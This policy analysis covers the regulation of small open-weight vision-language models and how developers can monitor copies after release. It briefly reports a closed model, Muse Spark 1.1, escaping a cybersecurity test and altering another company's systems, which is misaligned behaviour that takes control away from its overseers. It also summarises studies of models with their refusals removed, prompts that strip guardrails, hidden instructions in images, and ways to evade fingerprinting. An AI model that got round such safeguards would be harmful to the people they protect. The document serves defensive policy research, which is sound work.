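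Those examples also show that parameter count is a poor predictor of training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the lower threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and exceeded it.

### Why learning from a larger model weakens the measure

Liquid AI fine-tuned LFM2.5-VL-3B partly by distillation from a larger model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model.

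Suppose a teacher model has 100B parameters and took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well over the systemic-risk threshold. It generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a small model like Liquid AI's. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The small model's developer has to count this compute toward the systemic-risk threshold, which brings the model's total to 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twelfth of the threshold. If the developer also had to count the teacher's training, the total would be about five times the threshold.

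Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model would be a poor solution, because a model that learned only to describe street scenes would then have the same legal status as a teacher that could also write computer viruses. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was narrower. Besides frontier models, it covered models distilled from them, but only if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Even that rule would miss most small models, which are cheap to train.

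The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and defends using it because developers can easily estimate it. That defence is reasonable when the aim is to find the few models that might have unprecedented abilities, but it doesn't help with a 7B model that someone has fine-tuned to work out where photographs were taken.

### What the EU requires

A model is "general-purpose" under the AI Act if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission presumes this of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The presumption covers vision-language models above that threshold because they generate text.

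The presumption has exceptions in both directions. In one of the Commission's examples, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even when trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model that could only copy text from documents would probably fall outside these rules, although it would be just as useful as LFM2.5-VL-3B to a thief with stolen passports.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties for the provider of a general-purpose model:

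- Keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
- Give documentation to businesses that build on the model.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.
- Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

None of these five duties requires the provider to test for misuse. The documentation must include the results of any evaluations, but a provider could meet all five duties without learning how well a fine-tuned copy reads identity cards. Adversarial testing and risk assessment are compulsory only for models with systemic risk.

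The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could apply to an unusually capable distilled model, but is unlikely to apply to one that is merely good at a few risky tasks.

The upper threshold may also change. *Article 51* of the Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Raising the threshold would leave small models even further below it. Adding benchmarks could bring some of them within scope, provided the benchmarks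 covered fine-tuned copies.

#### Deadlines and enforcement

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. A model released in August 2026, like LFM2.5-VL-3B, gets no extra time. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises. The amendment postponed many rules for high-risk systems but, according to the National Law Review, kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

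Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for any provider with a worldwide turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have checked which category their models fell into, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on a model.

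The EU unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Because they have to examine the most advanced models first, they are unlikely to spend much time on a 3B document reader unless somebody complains about it.

#### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models don't need to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

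To qualify, the provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and cannot charge for any of this. The European Commission rules out licences that allow free academic use but require payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale.

Liquid AI's licence has such a condition. *LFM License* describes it as Apache 2.0 with free commercial use limited to companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue. According to Liquid AI's *Build with Liquid*, larger companies have to pay, while research, education and non-profit use is free at any size. By the Commission's reading, LFM2.5-VL-3B therefore almost certainly doesn't qualify, and Liquid AI has to meet the full set of duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

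A developer can add some safeguards without losing the exemption. It may verify users' identities before they download, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate. But if the download form collects personal data for anything other than security, the Commission treats this like charging for the model. A company that asks for email addresses for advertising may have to prepare the documentation.

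#### People who modify a model

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, a third is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or training on another 11 trillion tokens. If the person cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ FLOP.

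Almost nobody who fine-tunes a small model at home will come near either limit. Wang and colleagues made GeoVista-7B with about 14,000 examples. Even if each example had required processing 100,000 tokens, the training would have taken about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 500 times below the lower limit. Quantising a model usually takes even less compute.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that small businesses could adapt models without legal work, which is clearly right for a shop that trains a model on its own invoices. It expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, but GeoVista-7B shows that a far smaller one can do so too, at least for a single ability. Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would only have to document the change and the new data, and comply with copyright law for that data. Unless the model poses systemic risk, nobody has to test what the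 altered copy can do.

#### Rules for particular uses

Other parts of the Act apply based on what people use a system for, regardless of its size. A hiring tool can be high-risk whether it is built on a 1B model or a much larger one. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement.

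The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports. The ban takes effect on December 2, 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It mainly concerns image and video generators, not models that read images.

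### What the United States requires

No US federal law requires a developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it. The White House has set up a review of advanced models' cybersecurity risks, following an executive order of June 2, 2026, but participation is voluntary. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models.

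The exemption makes little practical difference for small models. The review focuses on the most capable products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would not have covered a 3B model anyway.

Testing matters more for larger open models. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a misconfigured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the same testing. A common objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out their safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them. Tampering evaluations are a better answer to the objection, because their results remain relevant after release.

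#### Bans and export controls

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to ban those that fail a safety review. People download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, and US law can reach both kinds of company. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would mostly stop law-abiding American companies. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that governments ban many things that some people still obtain.

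A ban would work better against large models than against small ones, which people can run without a hosting company. A ban on small models would still discourage companies and casual users, but a stalker who needs one 2 GB file could get it from an acquaintance.

Export controls have the same limitation. Khawam argues that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For the June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models, the chokepoint was the company's own servers. A government can also restrict the sale of data-centre chips, which limits who can run the largest open models. The equivalent for a small vision-language model would be controlling phones and laptops, so the only practical chokepoint is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

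MacCarthy reports that some administration officials had also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American models through distillation. Stopping Americans from downloading new Qwen models would reduce their choice of small vision-language models but would not affect copies already on their computers.

#### A safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would instead give companies a reason to publish safely. Companies would receive antitrust protection in return for regular, independently evaluated open-weight releases. Leading American laboratories want that protection so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

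The trade would bring more testing without a licensing system, and companies could decline it if they disliked the terms. But the offer is most useful to the few laboratories that need antitrust protection. A start-up that publishes one 3B model would gain little from it and would carry on as before.

#### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

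People who think weights are speech can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Similarly, researchers publish weights partly so that others can examine and build on their results. The argument for treating weights differently is that nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. They have an effect mainly when someone runs them, and governments have more freedom to regulate what a product does than what a text expresses.

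The comparison with source code is strongest when a university group releases weights along with a paper, and weakest when a company publishes a model purely as a product. Someone applying a law could hardly tell the two cases apart from the files alone.

If courts did treat weights as speech, a government could still regulate them, but it would have to justify the restriction. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to prove that a film was unprotected and to allow prompt review by a judge. Under a similar system for weights, the government would have to answer the developer quickly and show the danger. Showing the danger would be hardest for small models, because their misuses mostly leave no record. Laws against fraud or stalking largely avoid this problem because they punish what a person does with a model.

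### What China's draft export rules would change

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The American order in June did almost the reverse, cutting off access to hosted models.

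The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Anyone who has downloaded a Qwen model can therefore keep using it. But a new model isn't public before its developer uploads it, so its first release might still need a licence if it falls under one of the 23 categories. Until the final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

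These rules would affect people well beyond China, because many who build on small vision-language models start with a Chinese one. Even a simple licence could delay releases or make developers more cautious. The commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

China's main rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the particular risks of advanced models.

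### The UK's offence for tools made to abuse children

The UK has no special framework for open-weight models, but its government has proposed making it illegal to own some altered copies. As introduced in February 2025, the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

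This offence does not depend on a model's size or training compute. It covers a 1B image generator fine-tuned on abuse images, but not a much larger generator made for ordinary pictures. It also applies to people who run such tools offline. Police who search a suspect's computer for another reason may find the fine-tuned file, and could then bring a charge without proving which images it produced.

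The offence would not cover an ordinary vision-language model, but someone who used one to sort abuse images would already be committing a crime by possessing the images.

Parliament could not easily copy this approach for other misuses. No lawful user needs a model made to produce abuse images, so the public loses nothing from a ban on owning one. But a model fine-tuned to work out where photographs were taken may belong to a stalker or to a journalist checking a war photograph, and the file would look the same in both cases.

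### What licences allow, and who can enforce them

A licence can restrict uses that no law forbids. Earlier Gemma models came with Google's own terms, which listed prohibited uses. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the required notices.

Meta's Llama licences are more restrictive. Businesses with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission to use Llama 4, according to IntuitionLabs' comparison of open-model terms. Meta also did not license Llama 4 or the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could use other companies' products that contained the models. A French clinic could therefore use an American firm's app built on one of these models but had no right to run the model itself.

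| Licence | Main restriction | Likely to meet the EU's open-source test? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Keep notices | Yes |
| LFM Open License (LFM2.5-VL-3B) | Payment for commercial use above $10 million in revenue | No |
| Llama 4 | Permission needed above 700 million users; no rights for people and companies in the EU | No |
| Qwen License Agreement (Qwen2.5-72B) | Permission needed above 100 million users | No |
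| Kimi K2 | Credit to the developer above 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Probably, because the Commission allows conditions that require credit |

The same company may use different terms for different models, so Meta's Muse Glimmer may or may not have the Llama terms. A European business needs to check the Muse Glimmer licence for a regional exclusion, and a large business needs to check it for a limit on users or revenue.

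Normally only the licensor can enforce a licence. It has to learn of the breach, identify the user and persuade a court that it has rights to enforce. The last step is uncertain because copyright usually protects works by human authors, and a training program sets the weights. A fraud victim is not a party to the licence, so they generally cannot sue under it.

Large companies are easy to identify and have money to lose, so commercial terms work reasonably well against them. Liquid AI combines the revenue of companies under common ownership, so a large firm can't avoid paying by using a small subsidiary. If a company breaks the terms, its licence ends automatically. The model still works, but the company would be using it without permission, and Liquid AI could sue.

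The same clause has almost no effect on an anonymous offline user, because Liquid AI would never learn of the breach. Even conspicuous breaches can go unpunished. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### Choosing whom to regulate

Governments can place duties on developers, distributors or users, or concentrate on harmful acts whatever tool the offender used.

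The main advantage of regulating developers is that they can still fix or withhold a model before publishing it, so one set of tests protects everyone the model might harm. Developers also know how they trained the model and can study it more cheaply than anyone else. The drawbacks are that foreign developers may ignore the rules, and that a heavy testing requirement would drive out university groups before it became a burden for Google.

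A government that regulates distributors has far fewer organisations to deal with. Hubs also carry altered copies of models, which duties on the original developer cannot control and whose makers may be anonymous. But a hub that could be fined for hosting a dangerous model would have good reason to remove anything doubtful, including copies that safety researchers need. Small files are also easy to share without a hub.

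BSA favours rules for users. These suit organisations such as hospitals and employers, which know how they use a model, while the developer can only guess. A hospital, for example, can show how it checked a model on its own images. Such rules rarely reach someone acting alone at home, except where possessing a tool is itself a crime.

Laws against harmful acts cover that person in principle. Stalking and identity fraud are crimes whether or not the offender used a vision-language model. These laws put no burden on the blind user or the small developer, and they don't go out of date when models change. But they usually apply only after someone has been harmed, and a local model leaves the police less evidence. If offline tools halved the chance of catching a fraudster, the expected punishment would halve too, unless banks and police found other ways to detect the crime.

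Regulation of the small vision-language models of 2026 should rely mainly on laws against harmful acts, because reading documents and working out where photos were taken have too many honest uses to ban, and the models are already widespread. Bans on possession and distribution make sense for the few altered copies that have no lawful purpose.

The biggest gap is before publication, when neither EU law nor any US law discussed here requires a small model's developer to test for misuse. A compute threshold low enough to catch these models would also catch hundreds of harmless ones, and it would not measure what any of them can do. A narrower duty would apply to anyone who publishes a general-purpose vision-language model, at any level of compute. The developer would fine-tune a copy, measure how well it reads specimen identity cards and identifies where photographs were taken, and publish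 both scores. Small developers could keep costs low by sharing a public test set and a standard fine-tuning script. The AI Act guidelines already give the Commission a starting point, since they allow for benchmarks to help decide which models count as general-purpose. A compulsory misuse test for small models would probably require new legislation.

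## Monitoring and responding once the weights are public

Tests before publication can show what a model is able to do, but not who will use it or for what. After publication, the developer has no usage logs to check, so it has to rely on outside evidence such as download counts, scans of the internet, tests on suspicious copies, and reports from hosting companies, app stores and the police. Most of this evidence reveals more about copies of the model than about the people using them.

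### Download counts and family trees

Hugging Face is the largest model hub. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories there on February 28, 2026. A repository is a page that usually holds one model's files, and anyone can look up how often people downloaded them in the past month or in total.

Download totals can make old models look more popular than they are, because automatic software keeps fetching them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found this problem in Hugging Face's own logs from June 2020 to August 2025, even though they counted at most one download per user per day. For example, the automatic tests for the server software vLLM download a 125-million-parameter model that few people still use. To correct for this, they counted only downloads in each model's first year. They also built a public dashboard, but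 it relies on less precise data than the internal logs.

The download count on a developer's own page can also be too low, because many people get a small model from someone who has compressed it for home computers. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that shares such compressed copies, received 16.4% of all downloads, compared with 4.6% for the official account of Alibaba's Qwen models.

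A developer therefore needs to find the copies and derivatives of its model as well. Many model pages list the model the uploader started from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used this kind of information to build family trees of about 2 million models. With such a tree, the developer of a document reader could list its derivatives and look for any advertised as having a new ability, such as working out where photographs were taken.

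The tree is only as good as the labels uploaders provide. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that only 49.2% of the models examined had a label for their main task. Most of the others seemed to be experimental or inactive, so the missing labels matter less than the percentage suggests. But an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave that field blank. Even a complete tree would not show copies that people pass on privately, or what anyone does with a model after downloading it.

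### Tracking altered models

To track models with their safeguards removed, Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts.

Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five models with their original safeguards. The original models complied with 19.2% of the requests (48 of 250) and the altered ones with 80.0% (800 of 1,000). Some altered models with 14B parameters complied as often as those with 70B, so the larger models were not noticeably harder to alter.

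The compliance rates are probably reliable for these requests. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with a human 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. But partial compliance counted as compliance, and the test did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone. All the requests were text, and removing refusals would hardly matter for ordinary-looking requests such as reading a passport or naming a street.

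The number of repositories is less certain, because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models made for harmless fiction, and the search would have missed altered models with ordinary names. The 8,608 repositories had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Altered models are therefore a small part of what people download from the hub.

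A later study, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted altered models separately from their compressed copies. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies from January 2024 to early March 2026, an average of 2.4 copies per original. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until November 2025, when people began using a new free tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. After that, about 338 appeared each month. Models with 3B to 8B parameters, which run on many laptops, made up 41% of all entries.

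An AI model sorted these repositories and nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the totals are approximate. They also can't be compared with Sokhansanj's to measure growth, because the two studies used different search terms and inclusion rules.

Anyone can repeat this kind of search, but it depends on uploaders labelling their models openly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, says the biggest barrier to studying these models is finding them on a large scale.

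### Scanning the internet for exposed servers

Researchers can find some of the computers running open models with a scan, in which software sends a request to many internet addresses and records which ones reply. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using open models at home or on a rented server.

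| What the scan measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the scan | 293 days |
| Exposed servers | 175,108, in 130 countries |
| Servers with a model that can read images | 22% |
| Servers whose model can use tools, such as running code | 48% |
| Share of compressed and uncompressed formats that were 4-bit | 72% |
| Servers with standard prompts that remove guardrails | at least 201 |
| Servers without a clear network type | 19% |

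About 38,500 of these servers could therefore read images. The share of 4-bit formats confirms that most people in this group run compressed copies. The count of 201 servers is a minimum, because the scan could detect only prompts that a server disclosed, and someone running a model with altered weights would not need such a prompt.

Far fewer than 175,108 servers were available at any one time. More than a third appeared only once in the 293 days. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 servers, accounted for 76% of the observations.

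The scan misses correctly configured private machines. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is running on, so a scanner can't distinguish that computer from one without the program. SentinelLABS could find a server only if its owner had changed this setting, deliberately or by mistake. A thief who uses a model on a laptop to read stolen documents has no reason to change it. The scan also didn't look for other programs, such as LM Studio, or for phone apps that don't make the model available to other devices. Its total therefore can't be scaled up to estimate how many people use open models privately.

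The scan does reveal a separate danger to the servers' owners. Strangers can use many of these servers without a password, so a thief could use the model on someone else's computer to read documents, leaving the owner to pay for the electricity and perhaps face a police investigation. SentinelLABS also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in an image. If the model that reads the image can use tools, it might carry out those instructions.

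Other researchers can repeat the scan, and network companies can use the results to warn customers. A cloud company can disconnect a server it hosts. On a home network, the owner may be the only person with the authority to fix the problem. The type of network was unclear for nearly a fifth of the servers.

### Linking a copy to its source

Suppose a developer finds an unlabelled model that is unusually good at locating photographs and suspects that somebody made it from the developer's own release. A provenance test can help to settle this. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that needs only the models' answers:

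1. Send the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word.
2. Count how often the two models choose the same next token.
3. Do the same for the suspect and several unrelated models.
4. Report a link only if the possible parent matches significantly more often than every unrelated model.

For example, if the suspect model agreed with its possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 35%, the gap would be far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily produce a gap of 1 percentage point.

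Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, many of them small enough to run on a phone. Between 90% and 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real links. With more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because unrelated models trained on similar data can give similar answers.

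The test works on a model behind an API, so a developer could use it to check whether a company was secretly selling a derivative. It becomes less reliable if someone has retrained the model heavily or disguised its answers. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that whoever altered the model was not trying to defeat the test.

#### Tests with access to the weights

A tester who can download the suspect model can compare the weights directly. *SELF* (2025) detected 97.9% of the related models in a set of 65, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. It missed a model made by merging several others, because only a small part of its weights came from the source.

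A 1% false-alarm rate is low when a developer checks a few suspect models but far too high for searching a whole hub. Suppose 5,000 of Hugging Face's 2.67 million repositories were derivatives of one model. At the same accuracy, the test would find about 4,900 of them and wrongly flag about 26,600 others, so five out of six matches would be false. The search would also take a lot of computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting the relationships across a hub would require millions of comparisons, with thousands of new models arriving on some days.

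Other tests identify a model's family more reliably than its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens to which models gave the highest probability after 250 fixed prompts. For five models with a known parent, the parent was always among the two closest matches but came first only once. Usually a close relative ranked higher. The 4-bit copies remained recognisable, but their similarity scores with their originals, 0.82 to 0.85, were only slightly above the 0.81 that the two most similar separate models scored with each other.

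*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns that make models refuse requests. These patterns largely survived fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. But the method is vulnerable when somebody removes the safety training, so it may fail on the copies that a developer most wants to trace.

#### Marks, and models that read images

Developers can also put a mark into a model before releasing it, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a statistical pattern in the text it generates. Casper and colleagues report that current statistical marks can become undetectable after quantisation, fine-tuning or merging. A mark that doesn't survive quantisation is little use in a small model, because most people will run a 4-bit copy. In late 2025, no developer of ten widely downloaded model families mentioned any provenance technique in its technical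 reports.

Most of this evidence comes from text models. *FPEdit* (2025) described research on identifying vision-language models as still at an early stage. *SIF* (2026) has since proposed a method for these models that finds combinations of pictures and questions to which a released model gives a characteristic answer. The method doesn't change the weights, and it is meant to keep working after fine-tuning and quantisation.

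A test made for images matters because many vision-language models are built on a language model that also exists separately. If two companies add vision to the same Qwen text model, a text-only test might link both products to Qwen without showing whether one company copied the other.

The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can evade the methods with some effort, but the results can still be useful evidence. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting hubs to adopt them. A hub could test only the uploads that somebody reports, which would avoid most of the false alarms from testing everything. Unlike a human fingerprint, a match identifies the model, not the person who used it. Nobody can test a copy on a private laptop until the police seize the laptop.

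### Hosting companies and app stores

Companies that host open models could tell a developer about misuse of its model, but few people need a host for a model that fits on their phone. Altered models seem to be rare on the large hosting services. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one altered model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts.

Some hosts openly sell altered models. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai commissioned one with 24B parameters, and that other people then published 73 compressed or converted copies of it on Hugging Face. Even if Venice.ai stopped offering the model and closed every customer's account, those copies would still work.

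App stores have less information about how people use a model but cover more of the people who run one on a phone. A store can inspect an app before listing it, count installations and read complaints. An app description that promises to find anyone's home from a holiday photograph is enough to justify an investigation. A general assistant that could do the same thing would attract no attention, because the store doesn't receive photographs processed on the phone. Laptop users can also bypass app stores by installing programs from almost anywhere.

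Public code on GitHub gives some idea of what an app store might find. 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects there that used or recommended altered text models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware. The others could have had harmless uses. 10a Labs concluded that the project descriptions revealed more about how people used altered models than the models' own pages did. The count covers only public projects, so it misses programs that criminals keep private.

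### Incident and police reports

A police report is better evidence of harm than hub records or scans because it starts with a victim rather than a model. However, the victim of identity fraud rarely knows what software the thief used. The police may find out by examining the thief's computer, often months later and only if they identify a suspect.

Finding a model on a suspect's computer doesn't show that it was used in a crime. Suppose the police find image-reading models on 20 of 200 computers seized in fraud cases. If 10% of all computers had such a model, the police would expect to find about 20 even if the models played no part in the fraud. A saved conversation in which the model extracted data from stolen documents would be much stronger evidence.

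Police forces could record on case forms whether a suspect had a local model and whether files or logs connect it to the crime. Published totals would let developers and researchers check their estimates of marginal risk. The totals would cover only offenders the police caught, who may be less careful than the rest.

### Stopping downloads and removing copies

A developer that discovers a serious problem can take down its official files within minutes. This prevents casual users from finding the model there and alerts businesses that rely on it. If most people download compressed copies from other accounts, the developer has to ask the hub to remove those as well.

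Hubs can find exact copies with little computation by comparing a short code, called a hash, computed from each file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single byte or recompressing the model with other settings produces a different one. To find these altered copies, the hub would need the family tree or a provenance test.

10a Labs found that an account called Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of altered models, 11% of all those in its study. Some time after 10a Labs collected its data, the profile and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say who removed them or why. It reports that copies continue to circulate elsewhere and concludes that removing a model at its source does little to reduce supply.

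The removal may still have reduced the number of people who obtained these models. 10a Labs did not measure this, but a user who has to search through several accounts may give up. The hub could also have more influence over the people who compress models than over those who alter them. At least 1,055 accounts had produced altered models, while three accounts, including Triangle104, had made 52% of the compressed copies. Closing such accounts would have a drawback, because another of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, most of which had unaltered safeguards.

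Hugging Face seems to remove altered models selectively. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the hub had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, and many remained. Stokel-Walker adds that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the hub's enforcement of its own content policy more pressing.

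It would probably be a mistake for a hub to remove every model labelled "uncensored". Uploaders would choose other names, and researchers would lose the labels they use to find these models. Fiction writers and safety researchers also have lawful reasons to use them. A hub should give priority to models whose pages advertise a crime or whose test results show a dangerous new ability. It should also keep a record of what it removes so that researchers can study how far the copies spread.

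### Issuing a safer successor

Releasing a safer successor, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends, works best for faults that users want fixed. If a model often misread the dose on medicine labels, most app makers would switch to a corrected version as soon as they heard about it.

People who like the old model's dangerous ability have no reason to switch unless the new one is much better at something else. Even then they can keep both, since a small model takes only a few gigabytes. A successor that needs no more memory and works with the same apps can still reduce the number of new users who come across the old model.

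Some honest users will also keep the old version without meaning to. A program may specify a particular file, as vLLM's tests do, and keep downloading it for years. The developer should therefore put a warning on the old page, contact the accounts that publish compressed copies, and ask the makers of popular programs to change their default model.

### Acting against hosts and apps

Many people use whichever model is easiest to install, so changing the defaults can have more effect than removing an obscure copy. 10a Labs found that one family of altered models, Dolphin, powered 30% of the GitHub projects it identified. It attributes this mainly to Dolphin being in Ollama's own model library, which lets a programmer install it with a single command. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appeared in 14%.

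If Ollama removed a model from its library, experienced users could still install the file by hand, but many beginners would choose something else. Removal would also affect honest projects, and 10a Labs couldn't tell how many of the 75% it considered ambiguous were honest.

App stores can act more precisely, because they can remove an app designed for stalking while leaving the same model available to an app that describes streets to blind people. The stalking app's developer could still offer it on a website, but it would reach fewer people there, especially on iPhones, where it is difficult to install apps from outside the official store.

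Ollama's developers could also reduce the number of exposed servers by making the program require a password whenever someone opens it to the internet. That would protect owners who expose their servers by mistake, without monitoring what anyone does with a model.

### Strengthening the services where harm occurs

A bank can reject a fraudulent application without knowing which model read the stolen passport. It can also track how many applications rely on stolen documents and ask for stronger proof of identity when the number rises.

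Developers can help by sharing test results with these services before a release. If an altered copy of a new model reads 820 of 1,000 specimen identity cards on an ordinary phone, banks should know that a photograph of a card proves very little. If a photo-sharing service knows how accurately small models can locate street scenes, it could warn users before they post a picture taken outside their home, or offer to delay a holiday photograph until they have left the place it shows.

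These measures cost money and inconvenience honest customers, some of whom have no second identity document. They also do little for a person whose former partner already has their photographs. A support organisation can help that person decide which pictures to take down, but its staff need to know that a model running on a laptop may now be able to identify the street in a photograph.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

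A developer that waits for a crisis before deciding what to do will lose time while people continue to download the model. Before release, it should decide who will check the hub each week, what would count as a serious problem, and whom to contact. The company with the 3B document reader might agree on responses like these:

| Warning sign | Who is likely to notice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative advertises that it can locate people's photographs | The developer, while checking the family tree | Test it, and ask the hub to remove it if it is more accurate than existing open models |
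| The official model often misreads medicine doses | Users and app makers | Stop downloads, publish a warning and release a corrected version |
| An app built on the model offers to track former partners | An app store or a victims' organisation | The store removes the app and reports it to the police |
| Fraud with photographed documents rises sharply | Banks | Banks require a second proof of identity, whichever model the thieves used |

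The company should also publish an address for complaints and name someone with the authority to stop downloads, even at weekends. Small teams could share this work through a hub or an industry group, since few of them can afford to employ someone to do it full time.

### Monitoring on the device

Monitoring software on the user's phone or laptop could detect misuse that leaves no trace elsewhere. The program that runs the model could check each request and report suspicious ones, or the operating system could scan the user's files for known altered models.

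Both methods are easier to impose on phones, where Apple and Google control most of the software, than on laptops. A laptop owner can install another program to run the model, or replace the operating system. Criminals have the strongest reason to do this, so the monitoring would mostly cover people who have done nothing wrong.

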